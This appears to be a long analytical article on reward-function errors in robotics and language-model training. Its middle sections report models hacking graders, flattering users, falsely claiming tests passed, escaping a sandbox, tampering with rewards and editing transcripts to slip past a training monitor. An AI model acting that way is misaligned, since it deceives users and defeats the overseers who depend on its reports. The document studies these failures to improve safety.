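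That sample is hard to get right. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. EPIC's averages cover all the conceivable transitions, including jumps that have no meaningful reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that this means evaluating learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Its alternative to EPIC uses transitions that are closer to being physically possible. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose another distance that works better when the sample is small.

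EPIC needs a second reward function to compare with, which is the bigger obstacle for most designers. If both contain the same wrong penalty for a vase, the distance between them is 0, so EPIC doesn't reveal the mistake. EPIC is most useful for finding shaping or coding mistakes, such as a +8 that appears in only one of two versions.

### Checks on the trained agent

Once an agent has trained, the designer can compare its reward with a separate measure of success. Knox recommends first writing a reward without shaping, then adding any shaping as a separate function, and plotting both returns during training. With the unbalanced bonus, a delivery robot that walks back and forth for 100 steps gains 50 points on the shaped reward and loses 100 on the original. This kind of divergence indicates that the shaping is at fault. If both returns stay low, the agent is probably having trouble learning.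 Only three of the eight closely studied driving papers that used shaping reported returns, which made it hard to tell whether their cars crashed because of the reward or poor training.

A separate metric can share the reward's blind spots. It also stops being a useful check if the designer keeps adjusting the reward until the metric looks good. Participants in the study by Booth and colleagues did this and ended up with rewards that suited only one algorithm. Knox and colleagues accept two reasons for changing a reward after watching an agent. The designer may be tuning shaping that is separate from the true reward, or may have learned something new about what the task requires from the agent's behaviour.

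Retraining with a different algorithm, learning rate, random seed or environment layout exposes rewards that work only in the setting where they were tuned. This takes a lot of computing. In their 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues used 540 training runs to judge each reward for a 4 × 4 grid, combining three algorithms, six learning rates, three levels of exploration and ten random seeds.

Gleave and colleagues give a reason to also vary the environment. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward function ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A, which appears correct. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

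They also tested two rewards in a maze task, both from a method that learns a reward and trains an agent at the same time. The agents trained this way scored −5.4 and −5.1 on the true reward, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward (−5.2). New agents trained from scratch on the two finished rewards scored −27 and −31. The rewards were reasonable along the paths the original agents took, but not elsewhere.

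Finally, someone can watch the agent for odd behaviour. To test whether the reward is at fault, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the run just enough to remove the behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. The method works on mild faults as well as severe ones like boats going in circles. In the racing game, for example, the reward favoured the middle of the track, so cars stayed there and missed the fastest line.

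It helps if the person watching did not write the reward, because designers know what each term is for and may see what they expect. On the tokamak project, for example, the physicists recognised a misuse of the coils that the reward permitted. An outsider can also read the reward itself, which matters more for the long grading programs used with language models than for four numbers on a grid. The evidence for outside review is mostly individual cases like the tokamak. Reviewers can also be fooled, as the judges of the robot hand were when it only appeared to grasp the object.

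### Where the test cases come from

The designer who worked from a floor plan without vases could run all of these checks and find nothing wrong. The shaping would be safe, any ranking of runs on the plan would match the reward's ranking, and retraining on other plans without vases would produce more robots that behave well. A reviewer who watched simulated deliveries would see no vase break. The checks compare the reward with what the designer and reviewers already believe, so they don't reveal errors in those beliefs unless some of the test cases come from another source.

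The result of this check can depend on where the test cases come from. Suppose the designer who had the wiring of two switches backwards is asked to rank "press A" and "press B" from a description. The designer puts A first, and the faulty reward gets a perfect coefficient of 1. If the designer instead watches recordings of the real machine, where A ends in the unsafe state and B in the safe one, the designer ranks B first and the coefficient falls to −1. The reward and the formula are the same in both cases, but the recordings show the designer what each switch actually does. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead if the ranking doesn't reflect what the person believes, and a sincere ranking based on a false belief is just as harmful.

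Gleave and colleagues built a reward to defeat checks like this. It matched the true reward everywhere in the maze except at one "mirage" state, far from the goal and behind a wall, where it was higher than at the goal. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward using runs from different sources.

| Source of the runs | Mirage reward | Reward learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 | 0.069 |
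| Expert agent | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.057 |

The mirage reward looked better than a reward learned from comparisons between runs when it was judged on random actions or on the expert alone. But agents trained on it did worse, scoring −30 against −5.6 for the learned reward. Random actions rarely got past the wall, and the expert went straight to the goal. Only the mixture of the two, which often got round the wall and then strayed, visited the mirage often enough to reveal the fault. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any method that treats a reward as a black box, including watching trained agents, can predict behaviour only on the transitions it has tested.

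Here the researchers knew where the fault was, so they could confirm that the mixture found it. A designer has to look for variety without knowing what is missing. Recordings from the real site, agents trained on quite different rewards, and measures that other professions already use can all help. For example, California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the automatic system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that this figure doesn't account for how difficult the roads were and covers only two of the attributes a driving reward needs. But it comes from outside the design team, and if a car scores well on its reward while its safety drivers keep taking over, the team has a reason to recheck the reward.

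## Reward errors in training language models

A company that trains a language model has a large collection of graders to check, while a team that trains a self-driving car in a simulator may have a single reward function with a few terms. Graders are the programs, test suites and models that score what the language model produces. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. An error in one grader may affect only a small part of training, but the behaviour it rewards can appear in unrelated tasks.

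### How language models earn rewards

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model can already write fluent text and has been trained on examples of good responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated responses more likely.

A preference model can rate responses on qualities that are hard to compute, such as tone and helpfulness. It learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and it also picks up those people's biases.

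Code and mathematics allow automatic tests. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that types commands into a computer. It has to find every photo in a backup folder that duplicates one in the main folder, move it to a third folder and list it in a report. When the agent finishes, tests inspect the folders and the report. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, whatever steps the agent took.

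A rubric is a written list of criteria that another model applies to the response or to the whole attempt. Rubrics can cover conduct as well as results, but the model applying them can misread an attempt or accept a false claim because it is stated confidently.

Developers then combine the scores, which requires choosing how much weight to give each one. OpenAI, for example, asks whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

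### When the grader is wrong

A grader can pass wrong work or fail right work. Suppose a model gets a share p of its answers right, and the grader passes wrong answers with probability a and fails right ones with probability b. The model's average reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

Suppose 5% of wrong answers are rewarded (a) and 10% of right answers are not (b). A model that is right 40% of the time then gets an average reward of 0.39, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.56. The errors shrink the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.17, which slows learning, but the more accurate model still gets the higher reward.

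This only works if the errors are random. Suppose instead one wrong answer in 20 uses a trick that always passes, such as hard-coding the expected outputs. The grader's error rate is still 5%, but a model that uses the trick every time gets a reward of 1 and solves nothing. Training on this grader pushes a from 5% towards 100%, so an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

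A reward function can also fail correct work. For example, tests might require a file that the instructions never mention, so every honest solution earns 0. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task, and if all of them earn 0, the model learns nothing from that task. If one attempt passes by cheating, the model learns to cheat.

Anthropic has found that tasks a model can cheat on, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In a review that began in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments (tasks with their tools and graders) in its production training for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The share of the graders' verdicts that were wrong could be quite different from the share of environments flagged.

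Language models used as graders can disagree about whether a behavior became more or less common. Tian and colleagues asked two models to judge how often an agent retried a failed command without fixing the cause, before and after training on test results alone. The rate fell according to one model and rose from 29.7% to 35.2% according to the other.

To see how faulty graders can affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 of its own environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computer for running agents) and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its reward function and to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model before this training and on several of its public models,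 and none misbehaved as much. Ordinary training mixes faulty environments with sound ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the usual proportion of faulty environments does.

### Training the opposite of what was wanted

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a real error like that of the delivery robot's designer, who typed +8 for a broken vase. The team was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in ways that people rated highly. While reorganising the code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward.

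A bug flipped the sign of the reward used to train a language model. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for drifting away from natural text, so the model kept writing fluently. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model, now rewarded for low scores, soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line.

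Anthropic made a comparable error while training the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to a company account quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026). One dataset was meant to teach the model to report its misbehaviour, using conversations in which it had already misbehaved. But a bug trained the model to imitate all its turns in these conversations, so it learned the misbehaviour as well as the reporting. At that stage, it was about twice as likely as an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to continue a harmful response that someone had begun for it. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the dataset was used. The model was imitating examples rather than earning rewards, but as with a flipped sign, a bug taught it behaviour its designers didn't want.

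Both errors are design mistakes under the working test, because a faultless designer with the same knowledge would have avoided them. The developers knew exactly which behaviour they wanted, and code that did what they meant would have produced it. Both errors were easy to recognise once someone looked at what the model was doing.

### Reasoning that the graders should not have seen

Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this chain of thought for signs that a model is planning to cheat. If a grader can read it too, a model that writes "I'll fake this result" may lose reward for admitting it. The model can avoid that loss by faking the result without writing the sentence. Anthropic therefore tries not to base rewards on chains of thought.

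In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

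A program that checks whether a spreadsheet is correct doesn't use the model's reasoning, so giving it the reasoning might have no effect. But in some cases preference models also received the reasoning, and they could well score an attempt lower if its reasoning reveals cheating.

The AI safety group Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). It pointed to an earlier, separate error that had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and said Anthropic should have reworked its process then. Redwood also estimated that the larger error should have taken a few person-hours to notice, because someone reading 100 random inputs to the graders would probably have come across it.

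Revised figures weaken that last point for one of the models. thezvi quotes Anthropic's August 2026 estimates of the share of episodes that exposed the reasoning and went into training, and describes them as lower bounds. If each of 100 randomly chosen episodes independently has a chance x of being affected, the chance of finding at least one affected episode is 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰⁰.

| Model | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random episodes include one |
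|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |

Someone who read 100 samples would almost certainly have found the problem in Mythos Preview but would probably have missed it in Opus 4.6. With 1,000 samples, the chance of finding it in Opus 4.6 rises to about 86%.

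Redwood also suggested an automated test that an engineer could run on a large scale. It takes a finished episode, changes only the chain of thought, and runs the grader again. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the grader is using text it shouldn't receive. Redwood thought a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught most such faults before training.

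The effect on the models is uncertain. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to carry out a hidden side task, Mythos Preview escaped detection in about 3.8% of the runs with long chains of thought, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. According to thezvi, Anthropic now believes that the exposure made this model's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. Redwood guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but that these accidents aren't the main cause. It suspects that habits from graded answers carry over into the models' thinking, because the models don't strongly distinguish between thinking and answering.

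The exposure is a design mistake, because Anthropic already knew it wanted to keep the reasoning from the graders. The case of Claude Opus 4 is harder to classify. Graders could also see its reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to prevent this, so programmers had no clear decision to implement.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discourage sycophancy. But the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

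Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose graders initially score a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.15 towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.25 after any one change and by 0.10 after any two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, so training now favours it.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore found the error about three days after the release began and had undone it after about five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

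OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was prone to the same error as the new reward signal. The other test results also looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

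Most of this is missing information. OpenAI didn't know how far the combined signals would shift the model, and even flawless reasoning couldn't have predicted that from separate tests of each change. It also hadn't fully recognised how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In its first statement, quoted by the blogger Willison, OpenAI described another gap: "we focused too much on short-term feedback". The harm from flattery may build up over many conversations, which a thumbs-up on a single response doesn't measure.

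But OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and nobody had added a test for it to the release process. In that respect, the case resembles that of the designer who could easily have made a phone call about the vase but didn't.

### A reward that favoured goblins

A less serious error took months to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose was called Nerdy, and a reward signal encouraged its playful style. Nobody at OpenAI knew that this signal gave especially high scores to metaphors about creatures.

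Users complained about the model's overfamiliar manner after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and a safety researcher asked for a check of verbal tics to include "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but this didn't seem alarming. The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

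OpenAI then compared pairs of outputs for the same task, one with a creature and one without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to favour the output with the creature. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and has since removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so it had the same problem, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins.

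The designers knew that they wanted playful answers, but they didn't know that their reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. Missing information usually concerns the goal or the environment, but here it concerned the reward itself. This can easily happen when the reward comes from a trained model, because nobody can read what it rewards directly, as they could with the robot's vase penalty. The comparison of paired outputs would have revealed the bias at any time if someone had thought to try it with words for creatures.

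The reward only partly explains the behaviour. It applied only under the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to transfer. Once the model had started mentioning goblins more often, some of its outputs became training examples for later stages, which reinforced the behaviour. Correcting the reward doesn't remove goblins from examples already collected, so the company also had to filter its data.

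### Paying only for good conduct and passing tests

Developers can sometimes add information that a test leaves out to the reward function. If an agent claims its work passed a check it never ran, and the work happens to be correct, the tests pass and training rewards the false claim along with the work. Tian and colleagues designed MiRL (misbehavior-driven reinforcement learning) to withhold the reward in such cases.

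To find recurring errors, researchers first had Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, attempt 2,017 command-line tasks. A stronger model flagged 12,746 bad steps and supplied corrections so that the attempts could continue. Eight kinds of misbehaviour, including commands that wouldn't run and false claims about tests, accounted for 52.1% of the bad steps.

MiRL starts each training attempt just before a point where the agent had misbehaved. A judge model reads the next five steps and decides whether the agent avoids that particular misbehaviour. The reward is 1 only if the agent avoids it and all the tests pass. Adding the two scores instead would still give some reward to an agent that lied but passed the tests.

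Each row of this table adds one part of the method, and every row uses 189 training environments. The scores are percentages on two benchmarks of command-line tasks.

| Training method | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments, reward for passing tests | 43.4 | 17.6 |
| Environments where the misbehaviours occurred | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| Starting just before a misbehaviour | 45.3 | 18.0 |
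| Reward also requires avoiding the misbehaviour | 51.8 | 21.3 |

The stricter reward added 6.5 points on the first benchmark and 3.3 on the second. TMax-4B, which is the same model trained on tests alone with a pool of 14,600 environments, scored 47.4 and 20.6. MiRL used 35% as many training attempts as TMax-4B.

The agent also made fewer false claims about tests. In situations it hadn't met in training, the rate fell from 26.7% to 8.1% according to the judge used in training, and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to a second judge. TMax-4B barely improved, with rates of 22.5% and 28.4%. It also printed binary files as text about five times as often, a clumsy habit that its tests didn't penalise.

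Tian and colleagues take the judges' agreement as evidence that the agent did more than learn to score well with one of them. The second judge wasn't entirely independent, though, because the same model had flagged the original bad steps. The researchers tried only one base model and trained each version once. They also used Terminal-Bench Lite to choose which saved version of the agent to report, so Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a fairer test. The agent's lead over TMax-4B there was small, at 21.14 to 20.22 over 16 further runs.

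A stricter reward is also harder to earn. In 42.2% of the groups of attempts, every attempt got 0 and the agent learned nothing from them, compared with 27.3% when the reward depended only on tests. MiRL covers only misbehaviour that a person or model has already noticed and named. The other 47.9% of the bad steps were mostly specific to one environment, and the reward did not address them directly.

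### What developers now check

Anthropic traced the exposed reasoning to several misconfigurations in code that had grown messy over time. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Rewards and environments must now follow a common specification, which includes technical measures to keep the chain of thought out of training. The company also rebuilt its review process, which every repaired environment had to pass before returning to use.

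These measures answer much of Redwood's criticism, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work. thezvi quotes Anthropic as admitting that it had believed it had removed almost all the sources of exposure, then found more. New controls are meant to bring the share of exposed episodes below 0.1%, according to the brokerage Webull's news feed. At that rate, someone reading 100 random episodes would have less than a 10% chance of finding an exposed one, so Anthropic would need automatic tests to know whether it had met its target.

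Anthropic also checks environments for reward hacks before training. In its April report, Anthropic said these checks had caught many problems and missed others, and that it hadn't measured how effective they were.

Other models then monitor training. Anthropic tested a key part of this monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks, and it caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe. When Mythos Preview rewrote the transcripts once to make the hacks harder to spot, every hack that had been reliably detected still counted as severe. With up to 50 edits and a view of the monitor's reasoning, Mythos Preview got about 40% of those hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers this last test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

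The monitoring missed some hacks of the kind that incomplete rewards encourage. It didn't reliably detect when a model did only the part of a task that the grader would check, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in training longer.

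Reading what a model writes during training has revealed problems at least once. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version. The reward for honesty looks like a design mistake, since a careful designer could have predicted that a model would add caveats if they were rewarded. The notes were a habit carried over from tasks that did have a reviewer, so they are closer to faulty learning.

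Staged release helps only if the early stages measure something the reward doesn't. OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update didn't do this. It has since promised to add sycophancy to its pre-release tests, to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback, and to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when the numbers look good. Anthropic had more success with internal use of early versions of Mythos Preview, which revealed the most concerning behaviour when formal tests had not. The company added environments that penalised behaviour such as destructive workarounds and acquiring access without permission. But its staff were already using the model by then, and Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't know how risky the model was when it first released it internally.

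Outsiders can review only what a company shows them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's first report on the risk of misalignment in its models, together with an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up whether graders had seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning. Anthropic itself found and disclosed the errors in the later exposures, and Redwood could then work out what an earlier check requiring less effort might have looked like.

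## Reward functions written by language models

Language models also write reward functions for other agents, mostly simulated robots and cars. A person describes the task in words, a model turns the description into code, and a program trains agents with that code and returns the results so that the model can improve the code. This automates the trial and error that most reward designers already rely on. The method is well suited to removing design mistakes, because a computer can try dozens of rewards and discard the ones that work badly. It is less obvious how the method could help with missing information.

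### From a description to a trained agent

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* follows one real run of Eureka, a system that Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in *Eureka* (2023). The task is to press a button with a robot arm, and it comes from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

The language model receives the task description and usually the environment's source code, but not the environment's original reward function. In this run, it wrote eight candidate rewards, each a sum of terms, such as one for reaching the button and one for pressing it. All eight then passed an automated check that they were valid code, defined a reward function in the right form, used no forbidden commands and returned finite numbers for one step of the simulation.

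The system trained one agent on each candidate for a million steps. The best agent succeeded in 89% of its attempts and the worst in 0%, so passing the code checks was a poor predictor of whether a reward would work. Eureka kept the best candidate and showed the language model how each of its terms had changed during training. The model then revised the reward for the next round. For example, if the term for reaching had risen while the term for pressing stayed near zero, the model could give pressing more weight.

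The system uses the success rate to choose which reward functions to keep, although the agents never receive it as a reward. The success rate is therefore no longer an independent check on those functions, just as when a designer keeps adjusting a reward function until the metric looks good.

### Mistakes that the search removes

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. For each task, Eureka wrote 16 candidate reward functions in each of five rounds and repeated the search five times, for a total of 400 candidates. Its rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of the tasks, measured by the same scores that had guided the search.

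In the Eureka paper, Ma and colleagues started some searches from an expert's reward rather than from scratch. Eureka improved on the expert's reward every time, even when that reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at building a reward from them. If so, many faults in expert rewards are design mistakes, which a search can correct by trying other weights and formulas.

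Code checks remove a simpler kind of mistake. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sent error messages back to the language model until its code ran, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. Checking what a reward encourages is harder. One check in the *Bird's-Eye View* experiments required a reward function to give an expert robot a higher total than a robot acting at random, and it rejected none of about 600 candidates. The delivery robot's reward function, with its mistyped +8 for a broken vase, would probably pass too. An expert that takes the long route scores 4, while a robot that wanders for 40 steps, breaks the vase and then reaches the door scores 10 − 40 + 8 = −22.

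Whether the search then catches a fault depends on the score. Suppose it ranks the delivery robot's rewards by the share of parcels delivered.

| Fault in the reward | What the trained robot does | Parcels delivered | Would the search reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for steps towards the door, with no matching charge for steps away | walks back and forth | 0% | yes |
| No term for vases | breaks the vase on its way | 100% | no |
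| +8 for a broken vase | breaks the vase on its way | 100% | no |

If the score also counted broken vases, the search could reject all three. It could even find a penalty above 2 by trial and error, which would have corrected the mistake of the designer who thought 1 was enough. But someone has to know about the vases to add them to the score.

### Fourteen methods in one framework

Researchers have since proposed many variations on Eureka, usually testing them on different software and tasks. The *Bird's-Eye View* paper (October 2026) introduces BIRD, a framework that expresses 14 published methods as settings of a single program. Methods that share a step run the same code for it, so the researchers can change one step at a time.

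Six of the methods were compared on 21 tasks. Ten came from Meta-World and five from Gym MuJoCo, where simple simulated bodies run, swim or balance. Four came from Assistax, where a robot arm cares for a patient, and two from HumanoidBench, where a humanoid robot has to walk or crawl. Most methods trained 40 agents per search.

REvolve (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, *REvolve*, 2024) was the strongest method overall. It keeps a varied population of rewards and can combine parts of two, whereas Eureka revises only its current best reward. REvolve fell behind only on HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. RDA (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) uses a model to rank agents from images of them. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

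The researchers then switched 30 individual design choices on and off in three of the methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- using the saved version of each agent that scored highest on its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work

Most of the others, including many that the researchers had proposed, had small or unclear effects. More rounds also brought diminishing returns, probably because later revisions mainly adjusted the weights of existing terms. The rewards did not generally move closer to the benchmark's own in EPIC distance as the agents improved.

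Finally, starting from RDA, the researchers built their own method by trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The result, ERA-U, adds five simple choices, such as having the model describe the idea behind a reward as well as write its code. ERA-S is the same but ranks rewards by the benchmark's own measure instead of a model's judgement. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, both across all 21 tasks and when the researchers left out the tasks used in development. The researchers didn't vary the language model, so other choices might work better with a different one. The rankings are also based entirely on benchmark scores.

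### What people saw in the high-scoring agents

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips of trained agents to check whether those scores matched what people wanted. They judged how fully each agent had completed its task and, except on Gym MuJoCo, how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation measures how similarly the two rank the clips.

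| Set of tasks | Clips | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations have different causes. HumanoidBench rewarded behaviour that the raters didn't regard as walking or crawling. Its reward for walking combines an upright posture, a speed near 1 metre per second and low effort, none of which requires a normal gait. Nine agents that moved unnaturally could therefore still earn more than 75% of the reference reward (the one that comes with the benchmark). Of 73 naturalness ratings on these tasks, 70 were the lowest possible.

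On Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. One agent trained to scratch an itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward included terms for contact force, but they evidently didn't prevent this. The agent did poorly on Assistax's separate reward for human preferences. The benchmark contained the missing information, but a search guided only by the reference reward would not use it.

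The study is small, and both raters knew its purpose. For Assistax, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.00 to 0.76, which ranges from no relationship to quite a strong one. The raters agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54), which is harder to define. The nine strange gaits and the crushing force are stronger evidence, since few people would consider either acceptable.

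### Judges that watch the agent

Stating a requirement in the task description doesn't guarantee that a search for reward functions will enforce it. Lee and colleagues' instruction was for a simulated humanoid to stand behind a package, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka received the same instruction but selected reward functions by their numerical results, and its humanoid threw the package.

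RDA splits the instruction into smaller steps, and a model that can interpret images scores each step and explains what went wrong. Early in the search, the humanoid delivered the package every time but leaned its torso on the package. The image model flagged the weak hand contact, and the language model changed the reward so that forward movement counted only while both hands touched the package. The rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

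Across four HumanoidBench tasks, including the package task, RDA averaged 0.70 on this rating and Eureka 0.47, though RDA's success rate was slightly lower than Eureka's. GPT-4.1 gave the ratings and GPT-5 had guided the search, so the two could share blind spots. Breaking a task into steps can also cause problems. In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it, which resembles the mistake of rewarding a means as an end.

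Some requirements don't show up in images. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a model compare pairs of cars in a racing game. The model's judgments matched those of human experts 63% of the time when it was given only video, 71% when it was given only data such as the cars' movements, and 74% with both. The experts agreed with one another 79% of the time. ERA-U also gives its judge both images and data about the simulation's state. A judge could detect a force of 3 kilonewtons from such data if someone recorded the force and the judge treated it as important.

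The judge in the *Bird's-Eye View* study was also least reliable on the best agents. Its ratings of high-scoring agents differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Some of that difference may reflect faults in the benchmark. But the judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only by watching the clips.

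### Adding people's comments and preferences

If missing information is the problem that remains after automation, people should help most when they know something that the description and the score leave out. For example, Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, but the instruction didn't specify which way up, and the robot lay down the wrong way up. After a user commented on this, the language model rewrote the reward and the next robot lay down correctly.

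Comments can also correct design mistakes. Text2Reward's robot arm at first failed to stack one cube on another. The instruction was clear, but the arm didn't learn the skill from the reward. After two rounds of comments, success rose from zero to nearly 100% when the language model had also been given an example of an expert's reward, and improved less without the example. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, looking only at videos and learning curves, and tested just three rewards in each condition.

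The Gran Turismo experiment separates the effect of human comments from that of a wider search. The researchers gave the system a deliberately vague instruction to produce an agent that wins races, obeys the rules and shows good sportsmanship. They ran each version of the system ten times. They counted a final agent as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the course than the worst of five agents trained on the experts' reward.

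| Version | Rewards trained per round | Source of comments | Valid agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | a person | 10 of 10 |
| Text2Reward | 1 | a person | 8 of 10 |
| Closed loop | 5 | a language model | 3 of 10 |

The difference between 10 and 8 could easily be chance, but the drop to 3 is hard to explain that way. Human comments on a single reward per round apparently improved conduct more than training five rewards without comments. All the comments came from one of the researchers, so another person's comments might have had less effect.

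REvolve uses people's preferences to choose among reward functions. In each round, ten people compared pairs of videos and ticked boxes to mark what was good and what needed work. Hazra and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and passed the ticked feedback to the language model. New evaluators then compared the final agents.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid running | Robot hand opening a door |
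|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve with human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

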